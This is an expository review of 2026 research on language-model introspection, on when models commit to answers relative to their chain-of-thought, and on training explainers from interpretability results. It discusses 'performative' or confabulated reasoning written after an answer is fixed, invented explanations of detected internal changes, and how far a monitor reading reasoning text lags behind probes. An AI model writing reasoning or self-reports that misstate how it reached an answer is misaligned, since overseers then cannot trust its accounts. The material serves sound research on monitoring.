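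label(s) = 1 if w · h̄(s) is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The prompt didn't include w, so the model had to infer from the examples what the labels tracked. Because its weights didn't change, the experiment measures what a model can learn from a prompt, not what it could learn from fine-tuning.

Some directions were much easier to report than others. Llama 3.1 8B did best on the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and it needed few examples to do well. The other directions came from a standard method that ranks directions by how much of the variation in the activations they account for. Most of these had no clear meaning, but the model could still learn to report them to some degree, and it was more accurate on those that accounted for more variation. On all of them it fell well short of an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude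 that the reportable directions form a space with far fewer dimensions than the full activations.

If this holds more generally, an untrained model could report a step that matches a familiar concept but miss one that doesn't, even if both mattered to the answer. That would help explain why a model doesn't mention a "sum near 92", although the researchers use that example only as an illustration and didn't test it.

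The result may not show that models monitor themselves. A model can tell a moral sentence from an immoral one by reading it, so it can produce labels that track morality without self-monitoring. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that classifiers could match such labels from the input alone, which supports this interpretation. Ji-An and colleagues don't claim that their method reveals abilities beyond a model's ordinary capacity to learn from examples. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models are limited in what they can report than that they have access to whatever falls within that limit.

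### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

A model may also have a little genuine information about its own state and fill in the rest. Lederman and Mahowald found this pattern when they repeated and extended an experiment of Lindsey's on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They computed a pattern v for each of 821 concepts by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt about the concept. They then added it to the model's activations at one layer, with a strength α:

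h′ = h + α · v

The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model and would do so in half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of its coherent responses at the layer where detection worked best. Its highest rate of naming the right concept at any layer was 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for reporting a thought and 12.9% for naming the right concept. Neither model reported a thought in the 80 trials without an injection.

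When the models guessed wrong, they often named the same concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Guesses in general tended towards concrete, pleasant and common things. The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts, but they should have been related if the models were reading the content of the injection and getting it slightly wrong. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detected something unusual and then supplied a likely word.

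Three further experiments support this. When the researchers made the model appear to have already said the injected word, correct identification improved more than detection. When they stopped the injection before the model began to reply, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often, particularly after injections at middle and later layers. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while its correct ones came about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. This suggests that the correct word often appeared because the injection kept pushing the model towards it, not because the model had recognised it.

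The evidence for detection needs some caution, because an injection can make a model more likely to say yes to strange questions. With one setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. At the layers with the clearest effect, however, it answered yes to the genuine question more often than to any of these. Even when the models answered no, their middle layers showed signs of detection, where the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

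Lederman and Mahowald compare the pattern to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people detect that something has happened in their minds and make up an explanation of what it was. If models do the same with their own reasoning, a model that writes "I changed my mind at this point because the dates didn't match" in a timeline might be right about the change but have invented the reason. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments cover only injected concepts, but if it holds, confirming one part of a report wouldn't confirm the rest.

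### What a convincing account does to its reader

Fabricated accounts matter more if they influence the people who read them. In *Explaining Too Much*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied how seeing an AI assistant's reasoning affects people. They gave 559 participants an assistant and ten logic problems like those in American law school admission tests. One group saw only the assistant's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw its full reasoning before they could reveal the answer. They chose the problems so that the assistant got exactly half of them right.

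| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The cleanest comparison is between answers alone and summaries, because both groups used GPT-5. The summaries raised trust by 0.22 points, a small but statistically reliable difference, even though the assistant was no more accurate for that group. They had no detectable effect on the number of problems solved. The summaries also didn't help people judge their own work. All the groups greatly overestimated their scores, and participants' confidence was no better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones with a summary than without.

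Full reasoning appeared to lower scores, but the cause is unclear. The group that saw it used gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5, which doesn't reveal its full reasoning, and had to press a button to see each answer. The length of the text, the other model's style or the different procedure could explain the lower score.

Participants' comments help explain why the summaries had little effect on performance. In the summary group, 28.6% described working out their own answer first and then comparing it with the assistant's, which might catch a mistake. Almost as many, 27.5%, relied on the assistant as their main source of answers. Participants who read either form of reasoning also rated the experience more interesting and exciting, and these ratings predicted overconfidence better than trust did.

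Other evidence suggests that readers aren't so easily swayed. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the way an interface presented a model's reasoning had no significant effect, and that users responded more to how reliable the reasoning was. Participants said they used it mainly to check outputs and decide how far to trust them. This is reassuring about visible mistakes, since a careful reader can notice a step that doesn't follow, but less so about fabrication. Fernandes and colleagues didn't test whether their summaries were faithful, and their participants had no way to find out.

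## When a model settles on its answer and when its text says so

To check a model's account of when it reached its answer, researchers need a second timeline that doesn't depend on that account. They get one by interrupting the model, reading its activations, or having another model read the text so far. Letting the model continue from partway through its reasoning doesn't work if it always picks its most likely next token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) that such a model reproduces the rest of its original text from any starting point, so the answer would look settled from the first word.

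### Building an independent timeline

Forced answering, which Parekh and Goyal used to find the commitment point, is the most direct method. On multiple-choice questions, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured the probabilities of A, B, C and D at each point where they cut off the reasoning, to track how the probabilities changed. The method uses the whole model and needs no trained classifier, but it shows what the model would answer if stopped, which may not be what it was going to answer. It can also miss an answer that the model can't produce on demand. In the smallest model *Reasoning Theater* tested, forced answering did much worse than a probe, perhaps because the abrupt ending was unlike anything the model normally writes.

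A probe leaves the reasoning undisturbed. A simple version, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), reads the activation h at the last token before the reasoning starts. The researchers average these activations over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

w = mean(h | final answer yes) − mean(h | final answer no)

The closer a new activation points to the direction w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". This suits a single fixed moment. In the middle of a long chain of thought, the useful information may be at only a few of the earlier tokens, and an attention probe learns which ones to weight. In its simplest form, it has a learned vector q and combines the activations h₁, …, hₜ so far into one:

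aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

pooled activation = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

A classifier then turns the pooled activation into a probability for each answer. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on reasoning cut off at random points, using the model's eventual answer as the label. On DeepSeek-R1, the best attention probe predicted that answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the text. A probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so a weak probe can easily miss an answer that is there.

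A strong probe has the opposite problem, because it might compute part of the answer itself. To test for this, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This control is weaker than it looks, since random labels follow no rule and any probe trained on them would fail on new questions, however much computation it did. The original probe's agreement with forced answering, which involves no probe, is better evidence.

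Boppana and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor. They gave it the question and the reasoning up to some point, and asked which answer the model that wrote the reasoning would choose. They told it not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. The monitor can't detect anything the model hasn't written, and some of its lag comes from the instruction to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

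The fourth method, the logit lens, takes the activation from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one. It applies the model's final normalisation and the fixed matrix U that normally produces the scores for the next token:

p = softmax(U · norm(h(ℓ, t)))

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the researcher looks up the probability of the token that stands for the answer. The lens needs no training, but it can miss an answer that a middle layer encodes differently from the last layer, or one that takes several tokens to write. It may also show only which word is coming next. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that derived the number 16 from an inequality while the lens gave 16 a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 only at the next step, where the model wrote "Therefore,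 the minimum value is 16".

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe, forced answering and the monitor on two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They tested the probes on 528 MMLU-Redux questions and 157 GPQA-Diamond questions.

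On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering could often identify the final answer from the very start of the reasoning, while the monitor needed much more text. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. To put a number on this, the researchers fitted smooth curves to the accuracy of each method over the course of the reasoning and averaged the difference in slope between the probe's curve and the monitor's:

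| | Recall questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe against monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answering against monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe against monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answering against monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that each stretch of text helped both methods about equally. The gap between the methods could still be large, since two flat lines far apart would also score zero, but on the science questions the methods started close together. The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS.

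The probes had been trained only on recall questions, and their accuracy on the science questions averaged 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. A probe that transfers badly would make a model seem to settle on its answer later than it did. Forced answering doesn't have this weakness, and it gives the same contrast for both models.

Boppana and colleagues call text "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided although its answer can already be recovered with high confidence. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had given one option more than 90% before the reasoning began, and that never changed. "Performative" suggests an intention to mislead, but the researchers don't mean to accuse models of deception, according to *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire,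 where most of them work. The summary adds that a model trained only to be right may be acting rationally if it keeps reasoning when it is already confident.

Larger models seem to settle earlier. On the recall questions, average probe accuracy rose from 55% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters to 73% for one with 32 billion and 88% for the full model. In the smallest, the answer became readable mainly in the second half of the reasoning. Small models probably settle later because they have to work out answers that large models remember. But the smaller versions are Qwen models that developers trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, so they differ from it in more than size. Many of the probes on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions also failed, possibly because their training was unstable.

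Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that difficulty mattered less than the choice of model. They forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. Google's gemma-4-26B reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of the text, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43% to 68%. However, they excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without any reasoning, which are the questions on which Boppana and colleagues would expect the earliest commitment, so the two findings may both be right.

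### Does "wait" mean that the model changed its mind?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "actually" and then go back over a step. If these words marked real changes of mind, a reader could use them to place those changes on a timeline.

Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label three kinds of turning point: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. These responses had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Turning points are therefore associated with real uncertainty at the level of whole responses. But the rate in the confident responses was still about half the rate in the others, which is too high to support the researchers' claim that turning points occur "almost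 exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

In some cases the text and the probe match very well. On one programming question, the probe at first favoured an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to a different answer.

The pattern was inconsistent when the researchers looked at timing across many responses. They counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between steps, and checked whether a turning point followed within ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere. On science questions they weren't, and GPT-OSS gave different results again. Changing the size of the window or the shift threshold also changed the results. A timeline that puts a change of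 mind wherever "wait" appears would therefore be right about some responses and wrong about others, and readers couldn't tell which from the text.

### Measuring agreement and the timing gap

Li, Yang and colleagues compared the two timelines step by step in nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each step t, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer, p(t), and recorded two yes-or-no facts:

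- b(t) = 1 if p(t) is above 0.3, and 0 otherwise.
- c(t) = 1 if the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the text so far, and 0 otherwise.

Belief-CoT Agreement (BCA) is the share of steps at which b(t) = c(t). The Convergence Timing Gap (CTG) is the number of steps by which the internal signal leads the text, calculated as the first step with c(t) = 1 minus the first step with b(t) = 1.

Here is an invented example. A farmer has 17 sheep, sells 8 and buys 3. How many are there now?

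| Step | Text | p(t) | b(t) | c(t) | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The farmer starts with 17 sheep. | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | Selling 8 leaves 9. | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 3 | Now add the 3 new ones. | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 4 | Check the subtraction: 9 + 8 = 17, so it is right. | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 5 | That makes 12 sheep. | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | The answer is 12. | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | yes |

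Three of the six steps match, so BCA = 3/6 = 0.5. The signal crosses the threshold at step 2 and the text gives the answer at step 5, so CTG = 5 − 2 = 3.

BCA doesn't show which timeline was ahead. Suppose the model had begun by listing 11, 12 and 13 as possible answers. The string "12" would then be in the text from step 1, before the signal crossed the threshold. BCA would rise to 5/6 and CTG would fall to −1, although step 1 had only listed possible answers.

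The average BCA across all models and tasks was 61.9%. The lowest was 4.4%, for Qwen2.5-32B on a graph-planning task called ProsQA, and the highest was 91.6%, for a small DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions. The average barely changed for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the task matters much more than the model. But on MMLU-Pro alone, Qwen2.5's BCA was 90% at 7 billion parameters, 19% at 14 billion and 90% again at 32 billion. The timing of the model's reasoning seems unlikely to have changed that much and then changed back. A difference in how each version formats its answers seems at least as likely an explanation, though nobody has tested this.

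The ProsQA results are puzzling in another way. Models scored close to zero when they had to answer without reasoning and above 94% when they could reason, yet the lens often found the answer near the beginning of the text. In one case, a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters gave the correct answer a probability above 80% from the first step, then wrote over 30 more steps. If the model had settled on its answer that early, it should have needed very little of the text. Either the model does most of the necessary reasoning in the opening steps, or the lens detects something short of a decision.

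### What happens in the text after commitment

Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches with five overlapping detectors, which made 168,302 detections. They describe 58% of these as steps where the model kept writing after its answer had stabilised. They call these steps confabulated, though they say the label describes a pattern in time and doesn't establish that the steps were useless. In the sheep example, step 4 would count as confabulated because the text hasn't yet given the answer and p(t) has moved by only 0.01.

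The 58% figure may be too high. The detector requires a mismatch and a change in p(t) of less than 0.02, so it would also count cases where the signal stayed flat at a low level while the text already contained the answer. About 85% of these detections came from responses in which the signal did not lead the text by two steps or more. The share was 99% on MMLU-Pro, where the text usually gave the answer first. Many of the detections may therefore not reflect early commitment.

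In 314 responses that Li and colleagues examined more closely, the steps did come after the model had committed to an answer. The correct answer had an average probability of 0.85, and the committed answer never changed. They argue that real checking would have changed it at least occasionally. But the detector selects steps at which the signal hardly moves, so the sample would have excluded any check that overturned the answer. A real check can also look exactly like padding, as step 4 of the sheep example would.

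They also ran three causal tests. In one, they removed from a late or middle layer the direction d that corresponds to the answer's token:

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

At the most effective layer and task, this changed whether a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was right in 55% of 20 cases. On the hard science questions, it did so in 10% of cases or fewer. The signal can therefore affect the output, but the researchers reported results for whichever strength α had the largest effect. Strong settings sometimes made the model repeat fragments of the answer's name, so some errors may reflect a failure to spell the answer rather than a changed decision.

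Another test cut the reasoning at one of the supposedly idle steps and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step in the same response, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The 7.8-point difference is not very surprising, because the researchers chose the idle step with the highest p(t), while a random cut could fall before the model had worked anything out. The benefit disappeared on competition mathematics and hard science, where Li and colleagues think the cut removed useful computation.

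The best of the three tests replaced one idle step with text of the same length from another response and kept the rest of the chain of thought. This changed accuracy by 0.2 points, well within chance. The same replacement at a nearby or random step lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The contents of idle steps therefore mattered less than the contents of other steps, at least when one step was replaced at a time. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, where replacing an idle step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

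Scalena and colleagues corrupted more of the text. They altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics, either before or after the point of commitment, and then forced a new answer. With a fifth of the numbers altered, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before commitment and 95% when they came after. With half altered, it kept its answer in 27% and 72%. The comparison isn't quite even, because when the researchers altered the text before commitment, they also removed all the text after it, so the model had no chance to recover from the errors.

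In their experiments, cutting off the later text completely left the answer unchanged, but filling it with errors changed the answer in up to 28% of runs. The model didn't need the later text to reach its answer, but that text could still influence it. Similarly, when Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on recall questions as soon as the probe reached 95%, they cut 68% of the text and kept 97% of the accuracy. The lost accuracy suggests that the remaining text sometimes corrects a mistake, so training models to leave out text written after commitment may remove some of these corrections.

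### Is a recoverable answer a decision?

All these methods find when an answer can be recovered. Calling that moment a decision is a further inference, and there are several reasons to be cautious about making it.

A recoverable answer can still change. In the Python example, the probe gave the wrong option about 90% before the model corrected itself. Scalena and colleagues found many such cases, in which a model would have given one answer with confidence if stopped and later settled on another. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by building stability into their definition. They had the small model Qwen3-4B answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, in a fixed format that left the verdict until last. At each token they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible verdicts:

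δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The model counts as committed from the first token at which δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and after which δ never switches sides before the verdict appears. Commitment came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict on average, depending on the version of the task, and somewhat less in a stricter replication. Nobody can apply this definition until the model has finished, so a model can't truthfully report in the middle of its reasoning that its answer is now final, only afterwards that it had become final.

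When a model is forced to answer early, researchers can't tell whether the answer is a firm conclusion or a best guess. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may push a model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. Probes don't interrupt the model, yet they give the same contrast between easy and hard questions, which suggests that interruption alone doesn't explain the contrast. This agreement doesn't show that either method dates any particular decision correctly.

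A probe may also be detecting the next word rather than the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on an artificial puzzle in which the model discusses several candidates before choosing one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, and before it had mentioned the right one, a probe predicted the upcoming name 97% of the time. An identical probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22% of the time, with chance at 19%. The final answer became easy to decode only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 39% at four tokens and 86% at one.

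Han and colleagues found that this isn't true everywhere. If it were, much of the evidence for early commitment would be invalid. They ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, using general knowledge questions and an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Even before the text had referred to any option, the probe beat a fixed guess by 40 percentage points. The two experiments differed in model, task, probe and choice of positions, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. The early readings on recall questions probably do reflect the eventual answer, but a probe on a new task needs this comparison before anyone relies on it to date when the model settled on its answer.

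Li and colleagues measure only the probability of the correct answer, so their method doesn't detect when a model commits to a wrong one. Suppose the model in the sheep example decides at step 1 to add all three numbers, and writes 28 at step 6. The probability of 12 never rises and "12" never appears, so b(t) and c(t) are 0 throughout. BCA therefore records complete agreement (6/6), even though the model committed to its answer five steps before writing it. Parekh and Goyal's measure of padding has the same limitation. This is a serious problem for oversight, because wrong answers are the ones people most need to trace.

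The other studies avoid it by following the model's final answer. Zhang and colleagues could date eight commitments to wrong answers, which came about 19 tokens before the verdict on average. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, Han and colleagues' probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it wasn't detecting which answer was correct.

Finally, a model may not use the information a probe can read from it, as the passages in Spanish showed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found that probes could read the carries in addition problems from the activations of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. But when Dalton copied activations between 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries, the model never gave the complete answer that the changed carry required. A more flexible swapping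 method succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. The interventions may have targeted the wrong activations, but being able to read the carry is not yet evidence that the model adds by carrying.

Early signals seem to have more influence on some other choices. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reasoning models would call an external tool. A probe on the model's activations could sometimes predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the behaviour changed, the model's written reasoning often justified the new choice. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a model decided before it wrote its reasons.

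A careful timeline can still include a useful claim about commitment if the claim is conditional. In the sheep example, the model could report that it would have answered 12 if stopped at any point from step 2 onwards. Researchers can test that claim by forcing an answer after each step, and its truth doesn't depend on whether step 4 was a real check. None of these methods can confirm the stronger claim "I had decided by step 2 and the rest was for show".

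## Training models on measurements of their own internal computation

Researchers can use measurements of a model's internals to check its reports and to provide training examples for them. In the study that introduced the Paris and Rome example, Li, Guo and colleagues ran interpretability experiments on a model, turned each result into a sentence, and fine-tuned a model to produce that sentence when asked about the experiment. Each sentence records an experimental result, unlike explanations written by people.

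The model under study is the target, M. The model that learns to describe it is the explainer, which may start as a copy of the target or as a different model altogether. An interpretability procedure T takes the target and a question q and returns an explanation, T(M, q). Training then minimises

L = −𝔼_q [log p(E = T(M, q) | q)]

Here p(E | q) is the probability that the explainer replies to q with the explanation E, and 𝔼_q is the average over the training questions. If the explainer gives the right sentence a probability of 0.1, that question contributes 2.3 to the average, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Whatever T returns counts as the right answer, so if T makes a mistake, the explainer learns it.

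### What a feature represents

The simplest question is what kind of input activates a given direction v at layer ℓ. The dot product h · v measures how strongly an activation h points in that direction. If the product is high on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names".

The training directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, it had about 131,000 features per layer. The feature descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public website. A language model had written each description after seeing text that activated the feature. To ask about a feature, the researchers inserted v directly into the explainer's input in place of a word. For Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, they also trained a conversion layer that translated v into a form the explainer could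 use.

They tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training, and GPT-4.1-mini judged how well each description matched the Neuronpedia label. They also tested two kinds of direction that the explainers had never trained on: whole activations from web text, and differences between the activations for two similar prompts. These directions had no labels, so a simulator model used each description to predict where the direction would be active, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. All scores are out of 100.

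| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Held-out features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target's own copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

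The nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the most similar training feature, so it estimates how well memorisation alone would perform. The untrained model had five attempts at each direction, and the table reports only the best one.

Training clearly worked on held-out features. It helped much less on whole activations, where the score rose from 43.3 for the untrained model to 49.7. Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came close to the target's own copy on held-out features, but did worse than the untrained target on whole activations. They seem to have learned to label the kind of direction they were trained on, but not to read the target's activations more generally.

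The target's own copy also learned from fewer examples. When trained on 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. Li and colleagues say the copy needed roughly 100 times less data than the nearest-neighbour method. This slightly overstates the result for held-out features, where the copy scored about 54 (71% of 76.2) and the nearest-neighbour method scored 58.5 with all the data. On the other two tests, the copy trained on 0.8% of the data did beat the nearest-neighbour method.

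Descriptions of what a feature direction responds to provide useful vocabulary for a timeline, but they don't place anything in order. The explainers' descriptions also depended little on depth. When the researchers left the layer number out of the question or gave a wrong one, about three quarters of the tokens stayed the same.

### Which layer and token mattered

The patching question comes closest to a timeline, because its answer depends on which layers and tokens the researchers intervene on. The target model is given "Paris is the capital of" and must choose from France, Spain, the UK, Italy, Egypt and "unknown". It answers "France". The researchers then run it on "Rome is the capital of", save the activations for "Rome" in a block of layers spanning a quarter of the model's depth, and average them into a single vector v. Finally, they run the Paris prompt again and replace the activations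 for "Paris" with v at every layer in the block.

If the target now answers "Italy", the explainer is trained to report that the most likely output would change to Italy. If the target still answers "France", the explainer is trained to report that the output would remain unchanged from France. The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the position of the patched token, the layers and v, but not the result of the patch.

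Repeating this for other blocks shows roughly when the answer depends on the word "Paris". A patch in the early layers should change the answer, because every later layer then works with Rome. A patch in the last layers may have no effect, because attention has already carried the information to the end of the prompt. Li and colleagues' counts for Llama are consistent with this. Patching the last token of the subject changed the answer in 94% of test cases in the first quarter of the layers, 80% in the second, 72% in the third and 27% in the last. These aren't natural rates, because the researchers had filtered the examples to balance the two outcomes. Still, an explainer that learned the pattern could truthfully report that the answer depended on "Paris" early on and mostly no longer did by the last quarter.

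That is a small part of a timeline, at low resolution. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, both 42 and 49 became prominent in the last quarter of the layers, so patches of this size couldn't have separated them. Each question also covers only one patch, and the explainer never has to report which of two events came first.

The third question is what would happen if part of the input were removed. The researchers added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to multiple-choice questions, and the explainer had to say whether the target's answer would change without it, and to what. This needs no access to activations, only a second run of the target without the hint. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were entirely correct for both tasks:

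| Target and task | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, patching | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, patching | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, removing the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, removing the hint | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

When Qwen was the target, the other model was Llama, and vice versa. The copy of the target did better in all four rows. The untrained models did very badly. Untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of the test cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in two thirds of them.

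### How much the explainer reads from the activation

Li and colleagues retrained the patching explainers without some of their inputs. Leaving out the layer or the token made little difference, probably because each can be inferred from the rest of the input. A model trained to predict the layer and the token from the text and v was right 98.7% of the time. Leaving out v lowered scores more, but less than one might expect. Qwen's score on its own patches fell from 64.0 to 59.9, and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2.

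So most of the correct answers didn't require reading the inserted activation, v. Each model explained itself better without v than the other model explained it with v, so some of the advantage must come from something other than v. An explainer that starts as a copy of the target processes the Paris prompt much as the target would, and it may use that processing to predict the result.

The explainers may also have learned which positions usually matter. The published counts for Llama are enough to calculate how well a simple rule would do. The rule uses only the quarter of the layers and the kind of token (the subject, a connecting word, the original answer or another option), and always predicts the outcome that was more common in training for that combination. On whether the answer changes, it would score about 74 out of 100 on Li and colleagues' measure, which weights both outcomes equally.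 Llama's explainer scored 73.9 without the activation and 77.5 with it. Li and colleagues had balanced the examples to discourage such shortcuts, but one outcome still dominated within many combinations of token and layer.

The rule can't predict the new answer, so it doesn't account for the fully correct explanations. But a model trained this way to report timelines could learn a similar rule, that subjects usually matter early and the end of the prompt matters late, and report that pattern for every question. Like other guessed reports, these would be wrong for prompts that the model processed in an unusual way.

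### Does a model have an advantage in explaining itself?

Li and colleagues' main hypothesis, which they use to test for privileged access, is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Size alone didn't overcome this advantage, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than a copy of the target model on all three kinds of direction.

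But models closely related to the target did about as well as the target itself, or better. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, matched Llama 3.1 8B throughout. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version did clearly better, scoring 57.1 on held-out features, compared with 43.5 for Gemma itself and 34.5 for Llama. Explanation quality seems to depend on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. On one measure of similarity to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B scored 96.6%, the instruction-tuned version 85.3%, the 70-billion-parameter model 21.5% and Qwen 0.1%. Explanations generally got worse as similarity fell.

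Li and colleagues report this correlation and treat similarity as part of how privileged access works, not as an objection to it. They group the target with its variants and conclude that fine-tuned versions of a model explain it better than other models do. Li argues that a model explaining itself can reuse the representations and mechanisms it already has for understanding language, while another model must first learn to translate.

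This reply is fair if the claim is about efficiency, but less convincing if "privileged" means that only the model itself has the access, because then a sibling shouldn't be able to match it. If the reply is right, an outsider with a good enough translation should also catch up, and there is some evidence that it does. When Li and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model's conversion layer in advance to align the two models' activations, its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8.

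*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) took translation much further by training an adapter to convert one model's activations into input for another, using 469,000 examples to align the two and 950,000 questions about the text behind the activations. On a measure of how close in meaning the answers were to the correct ones, Qwen3 4B scored 0.369 when reading Llama 3.1 8B's activations, Llama itself scored 0.379, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.388. Most models still read their own activations slightly better than Qwen3 4B did. Because the questions were about the contents of the text, the experiment doesn't show whether another model can learn to identify which activations caused an answer as well as the original model can. It suggests that the main obstacle for another model is the amount of training needed to learn to translate, which fits the finding that a model needs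 fewer examples to explain itself.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. The researchers used almost the same pair of models, Qwen3 8B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and trained the other model to make the same predictions from the same 23,944 examples. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The examples covered a wide range of behaviours that arose in ordinary use, whereas Li and colleagues had used one kind of planted hint.

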